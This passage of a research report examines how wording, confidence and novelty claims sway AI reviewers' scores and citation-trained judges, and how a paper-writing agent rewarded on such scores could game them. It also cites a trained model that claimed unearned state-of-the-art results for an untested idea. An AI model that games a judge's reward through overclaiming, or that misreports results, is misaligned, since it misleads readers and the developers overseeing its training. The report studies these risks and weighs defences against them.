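Some of the gap between ChatGPT and the experts comes from noise. ChatGPT's scores are averages of many runs, while the expert scores are one person's estimates or departmental averages, and noisier scores correlate more weakly. But noise could explain the whole gap in clinical medicine only if it were so extreme that the expert scores were about a seventh as reliable as ChatGPT's, since (0.124 ÷ 0.329)² is 0.14. Noise also can't explain the negative correlations in some humanities subjects.

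A more serious problem is that a correlation between difficult wording and ChatGPT's scores could come from the topics the model scores highly. Earlier work on tourism research found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to papers with complex statistical methods and lower ones to surveys. Papers with complex statistics usually have harder abstracts. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) adds that the kinds of health and life science articles that score well depend on whether the model is given the abstract or the full text.

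Citations, however, were only weakly related to complexity in these articles, and the relation was usually negative. An author who made abstracts more complex to get better evaluations from ChatGPT would have no reason to expect more citations.

### Explicit claims of novelty

In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) also searched nearly the same set of articles for 282 three-word phrases such as "a novel mechanism". About 17.5 percent of the abstracts contained at least one. The average ChatGPT score for these abstracts was 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale than for the rest, depending on the broad field.

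ChatGPT-5 mini also scored originality, significance and rigour separately. In the health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour, so the phrases were associated mainly with higher originality scores. These differences would be appropriate if the claims of novelty were true, but ChatGPT would also produce them if it accepted every such claim, and it had only the title and abstract to judge by.

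Kousha and Thelwall tested whether ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher than their departments' expert scores would suggest. It did in 33 of the 34 subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. The differences were modest. In clinical medicine, the published ranks imply that in about 54 percent of random pairs, the article with a novelty phrase gained more from ChatGPT's ranking, relative to its department's score, than the article without one. Chance would give 50 percent. But the expert scores are departmental averages, so they don't show whether one article is more original than another from the same department. If a department's most original papers are the ones that use these phrases, they deserve to rank above its average.

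Other evidence on whether models recognise real originality is mixed. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 965 biomedical papers in which six models could partly distinguish levels of originality, though they were too lenient. They also cite a small study of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The human panel was more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers considered more novel, but ChatGPT-4o was no more likely to choose them.

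A paper's tone may also affect how AI reviewers score it. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers tended to undervalue human-written papers about problems such as bias, risks and limitations. AI-written papers kept a positive tone on these subjects and scored higher the more they mentioned them. But human-written and AI-written papers differ in much besides tone, so showing that a positive tone raises scores would require comparing versions of the same paper.

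### Confident and hesitant versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, had the language model Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. One pair of versions differed in how confidently they were written. Another pair differed in features that typically distinguish native from non-native English, such as a wider vocabulary, and neither version had grammatical errors. Six AI models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

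All six evaluators gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the hesitant one. The last two columns show how often only one of the two versions scored above the acceptance threshold of 4.5.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Average scores | Only confident accepted | Only hesitant accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
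| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Many of Gemini's decisions changed by chance, because its scores for the same paper vary widely between reviews (a standard deviation of 1.24 points). Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores vary much less (0.49 points), so the 21 percent of its decisions that changed mostly reflect the rewriting. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL accepted nearly every paper, so their decisions rarely changed.

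The effect comes mainly from hesitant wording lowering scores. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (words that soften a claim) per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6. A 9,000-word paper rewritten to sound hesitant would therefore have more than 120 hedges instead of about 14, far more than most authors would use. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. In further tests with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores every time, whereas removing emphatic words had a clear effect only with Claude.

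The rewriting probably also changed the substance. In an example that Macharla Vasu and colleagues take from their own paper, the original says that their method changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, and the hesitant version says "while seeking to preserve" it. The second leaves open whether the attempt succeeded, so a careful reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, where 1 is the maximum, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895. The methods, data and results were the same in both, so a reviewer who relied on those would have had little reason to change the score. But part of the effect is a response to weaker claims.

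The native and non-native versions received nearly identical scores. The native version did better 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native version, and none of the differences was significant. To check that the two versions differed enough for a biased reviewer to react, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to style. The native version then did better 2.2 to 6.8 times as often. The versions therefore differed enough for a bias to show, but the null result applies only to correct English, because the non-native versions contained no mistakes. More than half the sentences in every set of rewrites were also identical to the originals.

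Models that agreed with human reviewers could still be sensitive to wording. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with the human scores for the original papers. By the study's measure, it agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other. It also had the strongest preference for confident writing. Developers who choose an AI judge because it matches experts on ordinary papers therefore can't assume that it will ignore wording, though human reviewers might also have given the hesitant versions lower scores.

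### Which kinds of rhetoric matter

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, varied six aspects of a paper's presentation separately. They used 120 ICLR submissions that covered the full range of human ratings. For each aspect, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote one version of every paper with more of it and one with less. Together with the originals and some further rewrites, this made 4,200 manuscripts. Five AI models reviewed them, and the table shows the average change in score from the original on a 10-point scale.

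| Aspect | More of it | Less of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on quantitative evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Broad statement of scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The chance of a score of 6 or more, roughly a weak acceptance, differed between the two rewritten versions by 13 percentage points for evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. Because both versions were rewritten, an author starting from an ordinary paper could expect to gain about half of that difference for evidence and about a third for novelty and scope. As with confidence, writing cautiously about novelty hurt a paper more than writing assertively helped it.

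The three aspects with large effects are also the closest to the paper's substance. Claiming more novelty or a broader scope makes the paper's claims stronger, even when the data support them. Emphasising the evidence may draw the reviewer's attention to a comparison that the original left in a table, much as Feld and colleagues' editors moved main findings into the abstract. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the results and their meaning, but automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and code, so some versions may have changed the substance as well as the presentation.

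Complex vocabulary and syntax, the aspect least related to substance, had practically no effect. This conflicts with the idea that ChatGPT gives difficult abstracts higher scores because of their wording. The correlation in the UK data may instead come from topic or type of research. However, the two studies shared only one model, GPT-5 mini, and the UK scores were based on the abstract alone, which gives a reviewer less besides the wording to judge.

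Results also varied by reviewer. With the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 on average gave papers lower scores after GPT-5.5 had rewritten them to have more of these features. Papers with low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting, while those with high scores tended to fall. Li and colleagues take this to mean that rewriting works differently depending on the starting score, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern anyway. A very low score is partly bad luck, and a second review of the unchanged paper would probably have given it a higher score. The gaps in the table don't have this problem because both versions share the same original.

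Li and colleagues also tried strict instructions that required concrete evidence for high ratings and barred the reviewer from rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewer did not consistently become less sensitive to rhetoric. The average gap for evidence was 0.46 with the standard instructions and 0.72 with the strict ones.

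Kousha and Thelwall review several other experiments in which rewriting papers for AI reviewers raised the papers' scores without adding evidence. Most of the papers in this research come from machine learning and related fields, so the effects could differ in medicine or history.

### References that models recall from memory

A model that suggests references without searching can draw only on its training data. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. The suggested titles had a median length of 58 characters, compared with 62 for the original references. The suggestions that matched real papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

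This preference for highly cited papers remained after controls for title length, year, venue and number of authors. It is less clear whether models prefer short titles independently of citation counts. If highly cited papers have slightly shorter titles, as Letchford and colleagues found among the top 1 percent or so, a model that favors famous papers will produce short titles even if length has no effect on its choices.

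In a larger experiment, reported in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from all fields. The suggestions again had shorter titles than the real references, most clearly when the suggested work existed. Their explanation is that long phrases are harder to learn and to reproduce without error. A model that gets one word of a long title wrong may also produce a reference that no longer matches any real paper, which would leave mostly short titles among the matches. The suggested works that existed also included more books, which often have short titles.

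Fame seems to matter much more than the title when language models suggest papers to cite. About 90 percent of the real works that GPT-4o suggested were in the top 10 percent of their field and year by citations. Over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the share in the authors' own reference lists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found the same tendency in ten newer models. The real papers they suggested had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, in fields where the median is 50 to 100. The comparison with field medians is somewhat unfair, because human authors also cite well-known papers more than typical ones.

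A paper's age can also affect whether a model cites it. According to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), when contrasting one piece of research with another, five of six models cited papers that were on average 1.5 to 3.1 years older than those cited by human authors. A short, memorable title would do little to help a new paper if the model relies on memory, and nothing if the paper appeared after the model's training.

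### Papers that models choose from a list

Search tools avoid this limit by giving the model a list of real papers to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose from such a list when titles and abstracts are the only real information about each paper. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven models wrote short reviews and position pieces, each citing at most 10 papers from a random list of 30. The lists had invented authors and shuffled years, and left out journals and citation counts.

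The models' preferences were surprisingly similar, with an average correlation of 0.65 between models. The 12 most popular papers received 23 to 30 percent of each model's citations, compared with about 16 percent expected by chance. The models favored papers about core methods over papers about applications. Eight experts who chose from the same lists showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them made most of the choices.

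To test whether wording was responsible, Alemohammad and colleagues had each model paraphrase all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini then chose again from each new set. Four of the paraphrased sets shared almost no phrases with the originals but kept their meaning. GPT-5 mini's preferences in these sets correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00, after correction for noise. The correlation fell to about 0.92 for two sets where the paraphrasing changed the meaning. By a separate estimate, the content of the title and abstract explained about 90 percent of the variation in its preferences. Roughly another 5 percent came from the invented author details, mostly the surnames, which were unrelated to the papers.

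This is the best evidence that ordinary differences in wording have little influence on which papers a model cites, but it doesn't rule out a gain from deliberate changes. Every paper in a set was paraphrased in the same way, so the experiment did not test what happens when one author rewrites an abstract and competitors don't. The paraphrases also kept each paper's emphasis. An author might still gain by presenting an application as a general method, though that starts to change what the paper claims to have done. Jinadu and colleagues mention C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for making content more prominent in AI answers to general questions and in product recommendations. Most of the methods were ineffective, and any gains shrank as more competitors used them.

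The right terms can matter earlier, when a model decides which papers are relevant. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined models' mistakes in selecting papers for literature reviews and found that they sometimes gave too much weight to keywords. For a review of participation in open-source software, one model included a case study of type 1 diabetes because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. Individual examples like this don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that search terms can help a paper reach AI readers as well as human ones.

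Information outside the text can have a large effect on AI evaluators. Jinadu and colleagues gave eight models 250 questions on computer science, each with ten papers, and asked them to pick the best paper. They kept every title and abstract the same but swapped the journal or conference, authors and citation counts between prominent and obscure papers. The models changed their recommendation 39 percent of the time. Some of those changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice, but the changes tended to favour papers with the more prestigious details. In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none.

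Telling the models to ignore prestige greatly reduced mentions of it in their explanations but had a smaller effect on their choices. A mild version of the instruction made the three most advanced models more sensitive to prestige. If AI search tools behave this way in practice, they would strengthen the indirect effect of wording on citations. A paper that got into a better journal because of its writing would also be recommended more often because of the journal's name.

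## How much an agent rewarded on citations could gain from presentation alone

The developers of a paper-writing agent could reward it for the real citations its papers receive, for the citations predicted by a stand-in judge (a model trained or prompted to predict them), or for a model's score of the papers' quality. A change in wording that raises one of these numbers may leave the others unchanged or lower them. Adding a standard search term to an abstract could bring real citations from researchers who would not otherwise have found the paper, but a judge doesn't need to find the paper to score it. By contrast, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* reports that UK articles with harder-to-read abstracts tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT but, if anything, slightly fewer citations.

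An agent could also learn to exploit a judge's scores faster than real citations. Suppose one style of writing brought 22 percent more citations than another. Citations vary so much for other reasons that an agent would need about 800 papers, half in each style, to detect the difference reliably, and would then have to wait years for the counts. A judge can score thousands of versions in a day. An agent is therefore much more likely to discover wording tricks through a judge than through real citations, although it could also learn them from published studies of what highly cited papers have in common.

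### An estimate for real citations

The correlations between presentation and citations in published papers give a rough idea of how much an agent could gain in real citations. Suppose a presentation score explains a share s of the variance in the logarithm of citations, and this logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then √s, so raising the presentation score by one standard deviation raises the logarithm of citations by √s. Raising the score by two standard deviations, which would take a paper from average presentation to about the 98th percentile, multiplies citations by exp(2√s).

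If s is 0.01, the multiplier is 1.22, or 22 percent more citations. This value of s corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, about the highest that most studies found for readability. If s is 0.05, as it is for the storytelling index in climate research, the multiplier is 1.56, or 56 percent more citations. For function words, s is between 0.01 and 0.025.

A standard deviation of 1 is realistic but slightly low. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, estimated the variance for 20 combinations of field and year and got values from 1.0 to 1.8. Their overall variance of 1.3 gives a standard deviation of 1.14, which would raise the two gains to 26 and 67 percent. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) gives a range of 1 to 1.2 for journals, fields and institutions. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan found in *Universality of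 citation distributions revisited* (2011) that some fields have differently shaped distributions.

The formula assumes that the whole correlation is causal, that the relation is linear and that readers do not adapt. The table relaxes the first assumption. It shows the gain from a two-standard-deviation shift if wording causes all, half or a quarter of the observed slope.

| Share of variance (s) | Correlation | All causal | Half causal | A quarter causal |
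|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.05 | +11% | +5% | +3% |
| 1% | 0.10 | +22% | +11% | +5% |
| 5% | 0.22 | +56% | +25% | +12% |

The causal effect of presentation on citations is probably much smaller than the correlation suggests, because journals, topics and the importance of the results affect both the writing and the citations. In the study where storytelling explained 5 percent of the variation in citations, the journal alone explained 43 percent. The editing experiment with economists suggested a citation gain of only about 3 to 8 percent from getting papers into better journals, plus an unknown direct effect on readers.

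The true gain could still be larger than the "all causal" column shows. Readability formulas measure clarity badly, so they understate the share of variance that clarity explains. If random error made up half the variance of a score with s = 0.01, the true share would be 0.02 and the gain from a two-standard-deviation shift would be 33 percent. Confounders can also hide a benefit, for example if researchers with more important results write less clearly.

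The assumption of a straight line becomes riskier as the agent moves further from ordinary papers. The same kind of extrapolation produced the ideal orthopaedics title with five words of about 40 letters each. In Armstrong's experiment, readers gave lower ratings to passages that were much simpler than anything in the easiest journals. An agent could leave the normal range without any single feature looking odd. Suppose the presentation score is an equally weighted sum of ten independent features, and the agent shifts each by two standard deviations. The total then moves by 6.3 standard deviations, because the agent shifts every feature in the same direction, whereas in ordinary papers they partly cancel out. The formula would predict 88 percent more citations for s = 0.01, and about four times as many for s = 0.05. Almost no published papers lie that far out, so no data support either prediction.

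Readers would probably adapt too. If they noticed that bold abstracts often led to weak papers, they might start to discount such abstracts, which would reduce the gain for an agent that started writing them late. As with promotional language, any advantage that comes at the expense of other papers would also shrink as more papers gained it.

Even the larger estimated gains are small compared with how much citations vary between papers. If the natural log of citations has a standard deviation of 1, a paper at the 90th percentile has about 13 times as many citations as one at the 10th. A gain of 22 percent would lift the median paper to the 58th percentile, and a gain of 56 percent would lift it to the 67th. A paper one standard deviation above average has 2.7 times the citations of the median paper. Some of that difference is luck, but topic and results account for much of the rest.

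An agent rewarded on real citations could therefore gain more from better research than from better presentation. It would still have good reason to improve presentation, since rewriting an abstract takes seconds and a better experiment may take months.

### Revising papers to fit a citation model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, built a system that revises papers to increase their predicted citations. They used 26,707 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The system works in two stages:

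1. One language model proposes a list of criteria, and another scores every paper on each criterion from 0 to 10. A regression then predicts the papers' citations after 12 months from these scores. The first model keeps changing the criteria to make the predictions more accurate.
2. A language model rewrites a paper to score higher on the final criteria. The system scores each new version, keeps the best and tries again, up to 120 times.

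The rewriting model has instructions to change only "the writing, framing, and structure", and the system blocks edits to tables of results.

It is unclear how well the criteria predict citations. The best version was off by an average of 1.92 citations per paper, counting only those Semantic Scholar classes as "influential", which leaves out passing mentions. The papers averaged 2.07 of these, so predicting zero for every paper would be off by 2.07 on average, which is almost as good. However, Zhao and colleagues also report that predicting the average for every paper was off by 5.3, which is impossible if the counts average 2.07. No paper can be more than 2.07 below the average, and the total deviations above and below it must be equal, so the mean error could be at most 4.14. The errors may refer to a different citation count.

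With OpenAI's o3 model, revision raised the predicted quality of papers near the acceptance threshold by 3.33 points out of 10. The rise was 1.24 points without the citation-based criteria and 1.46 without the repeated search. Papers that human reviewers had rated highly gained less, 1.67 points.

Better prose alone can't explain a rise of 3.33 points. The published list, which Zhao and colleagues obtained with the o1 model, has 61 criteria, only six of them about writing and presentation. If those six had risen from 0 to 10, the average would have gone up by about one point. Assuming that o3 used a similar list, the scoring model must also have raised its marks on other criteria. Changing the text can make a paper better on some of these, such as whether it explains its motivation or discusses its limitations. Marks on others, such as the quality of the data and the strength of the comparison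 methods, should not change when the experiments stay the same.

Human readers also preferred the revisions. Three participants judged each pair without knowing which version was revised, and all participants had or were studying for a relevant PhD. At least two of the three chose the revision in 287 of 364 pairs (79 percent), and 74.5 percent of individual votes went to the revisions. The published confidence interval of 70.1 to 79.0 percent fits the percentage of votes. The interval for the percentage of pairs would be about 74 to 83 percent.

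The 79 percent reported by Zhao and colleagues describes preferences between two versions of the same text, from people who were told to judge mainly the writing and presentation. One criterion was whether a version made the work's significance "more apparent and compelling", which either a clearer explanation or a bolder claim could achieve. The study did not measure real citations of the revised papers. Researchers choosing what to cite compare different papers, and might cite the original and the revision equally often.

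The predicted gain is a poor substitute for a measured one because the regression was fitted to papers as their authors wrote them. In those papers, a high originality score often goes with an original idea, but that link weakens once a program edits the text to raise the score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also warn that people could use such a system to game perceived impact.

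### Judges that learn from citations

*APRES* trained only its regression on citations, not the model that scored the papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a language model to judge papers. They showed it the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers from the same specialised area and period, and rewarded it for picking the one with more citations. The training set had 720,341 pairs. The best judge was right on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs in which one paper had at least twice the citations of the other. An answer counted as correct only if the judge also picked the right paper when the order was reversed.

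Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge relied on famous names or popular topics. In 541 test pairs, both papers had the same computer scientist among their authors and came from the same quarter and area. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were similar in meaning. On these pairs, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. But they report no control for wording in the main text or the appendices. The judge saw the original abstracts, including any praise and statement of the results. To test for an effect of wording, they could paraphrase both abstracts in each pair and see whether accuracy falls.

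Wording probably accounts for only a small part of that accuracy. A judge that used only presentation would be right on about 55 percent of pairs with such large gaps if presentation explains 1 percent of the variance in log citations, and on about 60 percent if it explains 5 percent. The rest of the accuracy must come from topic, method, results or other content. But a judge that gives wording little weight can still reward an agent for it. If the agent's topic and results are fixed, it can change only the wording, and even slightly higher scores for one style will train it to use that style more.

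Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation-trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. This model writes the title and abstract of an imagined paper, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins against other attempts at the same task. In a vote by three AI models, the larger trained model's ideas beat those from before its training 81.5 percent of the time. The figure was still 73.0 percent when the judge used for the reward had no training on citations, so most of the improvement over an even 50 percent did not depend on citation data. The ideas may have become better in ways that any competent judge would recognise, or the model may have learned to write abstracts that AI judges prefer.

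The voting models picked the more cited paper in 84.4 percent of pairs of real papers, which Tong and colleagues offer as evidence that the vote is a reasonable measure. That accuracy may not carry over to abstracts written by a model trained against a similar judge. Nobody carried out the research those abstracts propose, so the votes on them can't be checked against citations.

### Scores for quality

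*Review Arcade* (2026) reports that superficial automated rewriting raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36 percent of papers, which could push borderline papers past an acceptance threshold. When the system was also free to make up evidence, scores rose significantly among rejected papers but not across all papers. Some scores would rise on a second review even without edits, so the 36 percent is informative only when compared with the share of papers whose scores fell.

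Chance matters even more when an agent tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of half a point, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in an earlier experiment. If an agent writes 100 versions of equal quality, the highest score will be about 1.25 points above the paper's true average. A fresh review would remove this apparent gain, but an agent rewarded on the first score would keep it.

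A text can get a higher AI rating without being clearer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording abstracts raised their AI ratings, even though the reworded abstracts scored slightly lower on an automatic measure of fluency.

### Communicating and gaming

An edit to a paper's presentation improves communication if it brings readers' beliefs about the paper closer to what its evidence supports. It games the reward if it moves those beliefs further away, or if it raises a score without helping any reader.

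Moving the result to the first sentence of the invented insomnia abstract at the start of this report would be communication, because it would help readers decide whether the trial is relevant to them. Some readers who might otherwise have stopped reading would then justifiably cite it. Dropping "may" and "some" from the conclusion would be gaming. Mentioning cognitive behavioural therapy, which the trial did not test, to attract people searching for it would also be gaming.

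There is a good case for letting an agent keep the gains from clear writing. Explaining a result well is part of a researcher's job, because people can't build on a result they haven't found or don't understand. The economists who preferred the edited papers were reacting to text that was easier to use and no more hyped than the originals. A reward that ignored clarity would encourage agents to produce papers that are correct but hard to follow.

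The argument against polishing papers to gain citations is that citations are supposed to reward contributions to knowledge, and even honest polish can distort that. If two papers report equally good evidence and the clearer one takes citations from the other, total knowledge has not increased. Readers may even pass over a better study because it is less well written. An agent that can polish every paper with almost no effort would gain this advantage thousands of times, mostly by taking citations from authors who cannot do the same.

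This objection is weaker if clear writing spreads, because every reader saves time even though no paper gains citations relative to the others. Overclaiming has no such benefit, because if all authors exaggerate, readers must check every claim and strong wording loses its meaning.

Citation counts and judges' scores don't show why they rose. In the experiments on AI reviewers, making the evidence more prominent raised scores, and so did asserting novelty more strongly. An agent trained on such scores would learn to do both. To separate the two effects, researchers could show each person one version of an abstract and ask how large the effect is, how certain it is and whom it applies to. Answers closer to those of experts who had studied the full paper would indicate better communication. If a new version attracted more interest but made the answers less accurate, the gain would come from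 misleading people.

### Rewording before scoring

One remedy is to remove persuasive wording from the text before the judge evaluates it. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a small language model to propose research ideas. The reward is based on individual researchers' preferences, not citations. Two PhD researchers and three AI models each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model learned to predict each rater's ratings.

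During training, another model first rewrites every new idea in "plain, restrained, humble, concrete language". It removes unsupported certainty and words such as "revolutionary", and has instructions to leave the scientific content alone. The reward model then scores the rewritten version. The full reward is:

reward = preference score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

The quality penalties cover faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each ranges from 0 to 1. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches 2 points at 4,000, so that the model can't raise its reward simply by writing more.

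To test the rewording step, Gu and colleagues trained a version of the system without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, compared ideas from both versions on 76 research requests and preferred the full system's in 45 (59 percent). This is compatible with no difference, since two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 14 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the full system's share of wins runs from about 48 to 70 percent, and reliably detecting a true share of 59 percent would take about 230 comparisons. The full system also won 69 of 76 comparisons against a version without the quality penalties, too many to attribute to chance.

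The test may also have understated the effect of rewording, because both versions of the idea-writing model were told to use restrained language and avoid promotional framing. Without those instructions, an agent might produce more persuasive wording for the test to remove. In the full system, wording can also affect the reward through the quality judge, which scores the idea as originally written. Persuasive text could lower the penalties even if it had no effect on the preference score.

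A more direct test would be to write one idea in a plain and a promotional version and pass both through the rewriting model. If the method works, the two versions should receive nearly the same preference score. This would measure how well rewriting removes the effect of wording on the reward, whereas the 76 comparisons measure only which ideas one AI model liked.

The rewriting model can also make mistakes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists problems in AI rewrites of abstracts, including missing numbers and method names, details that were not in the original, and undefined abbreviations. In one case, the rewrite no longer described an increase as weak. A neutral rewrite with that error would make the claim stronger, which is the opposite of its purpose. Gu and colleagues say future work should check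 whether their rewriting preserves the content. The same errors are a problem for *APRES*, where an edit meant to improve only the presentation could change a claim unnoticed.

### Scoring extracted ideas

A second remedy is to train the judge on the content of papers rather than their prose. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise the approach of Tong and colleagues because a judge trained on abstracts can pick up surface cues, such as how authors phrase their results or how popular the topic is. They used a language model to extract the research goal and a description of the idea, without the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They then trained a reward model to place each goal and idea in one of five groups by citations per year. It chose the right group 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent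 for GPT-5 without such training and about 20 percent for random guessing.

Extraction gives the reward model less opportunity to learn that a particular style goes with citations, since one model wrote all the descriptions. The reward model can still learn which topics are popular, because the goal and the idea reveal the topic. Extraction also helps only while the reward model is being trained. When Kale and colleagues later trained a model to propose ideas, the reward model scored its text directly, without extracting the content first, so the idea-writing model could still gain from wording that the reward model happened to score higher.

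One of their examples suggests that overclaiming can survive this process, even though the extraction was supposed to keep results out. The trained model proposed a system for detecting faces forged to fool a camera, and wrote that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled samples, though nobody had built or tested it. The evaluation still counted the idea as impactful and praised its technical detail. Before this training, the model described a more ordinary design and claimed no such result. One example can't show how common this is.

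The evaluation depends on AI judges too. By majority vote, three of them rated 52 percent of the trained model's ideas as impactful, up from 31 percent before training. But GPT-4.1 judged 82 percent of the trained model's ideas impactful, and GPT-5.1 only 20 percent. All three rated more ideas as impactful after training, though Kale and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have stylistic biases.

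For finished papers, leaving out the results would discard much of what makes research worth citing. A judge would need an extract that includes the data, the effect sizes and their uncertainty. The extracting model would have to take these from tables and code where possible, because copying the authors' summary would also copy any exaggeration in it.

### Adjusting for style

The third remedy is to measure a text's style and subtract the benefit expected from that style from the reward, without changing the text. Counting promotional words would penalise authors whose results really are new. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) developed a better measure in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* and applied it to 8,485 ICLR submissions. A language model extracts each paper's methods, experiments and results, then uses them to write 30 new abstracts in styles from cautious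 to visionary. GPT-4o compares the real abstract with each new one and decides which makes the stronger claims.

The Bradley–Terry model uses these comparisons to give each abstract a strength π. It assumes that abstract A beats abstract B with probability π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B)), so an abstract twice as strong as another should win two comparisons out of three. Since all the comparison abstracts describe the same experiments, a paper with excellent results does not automatically get a high score for stating them. The scores depended little on which styles Qiu and colleagues used. When they split the 30 styles into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.89 on average.

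Papers with more visionary abstracts had more citations, even after adjusting for the referees' assessments. This is some evidence that framing attracts citations separately from quality. But referees' scores are noisy, and a paper can open up an important subject without impressing them. Such a paper would merit both a visionary abstract and citations.

That uncertainty makes it hard to choose the size of the adjustment. Suppose the logarithm of citations rises by 0.1 for each standard deviation of rhetorical strength. A developer could subtract 0.1 per standard deviation from the reward, which would cancel the 22 percent advantage of an abstract two standard deviations above average. But if rhetoric causes only half of that increase, and the other half comes from bolder abstracts describing more important research, the adjustment is twice as large as it should be. An accurate abstract with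 rhetoric that strong would lose about 10 percent, and an agent could raise its reward by underselling good work.

Underselling is a particular risk with this measure, because its definition of a weaker style includes stressing limitations and staying close to earlier work. Penalising every strong claim would reward agents that hedge everything. Penalising only claims that go beyond the evidence would make more sense, but someone would then have to judge how much the evidence supports, which is much of what a referee does.

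An adjustment also corrects only for the style features it measures. If the agent loses reward for visionary framing, it can turn to other features, such as more impressive technical vocabulary. Developers would have to keep checking which features predict the judge's score when the content stays the same, and update the adjustment as the agent changes.

Neutral rewording also removes the reward for clear writing. Extraction does the same if it is part of the scoring, because a confusing paper and a clear one could produce the same extract. Developers who want readable papers would need to reward clarity separately, for example by testing how accurately readers can state the main result and its uncertainty.
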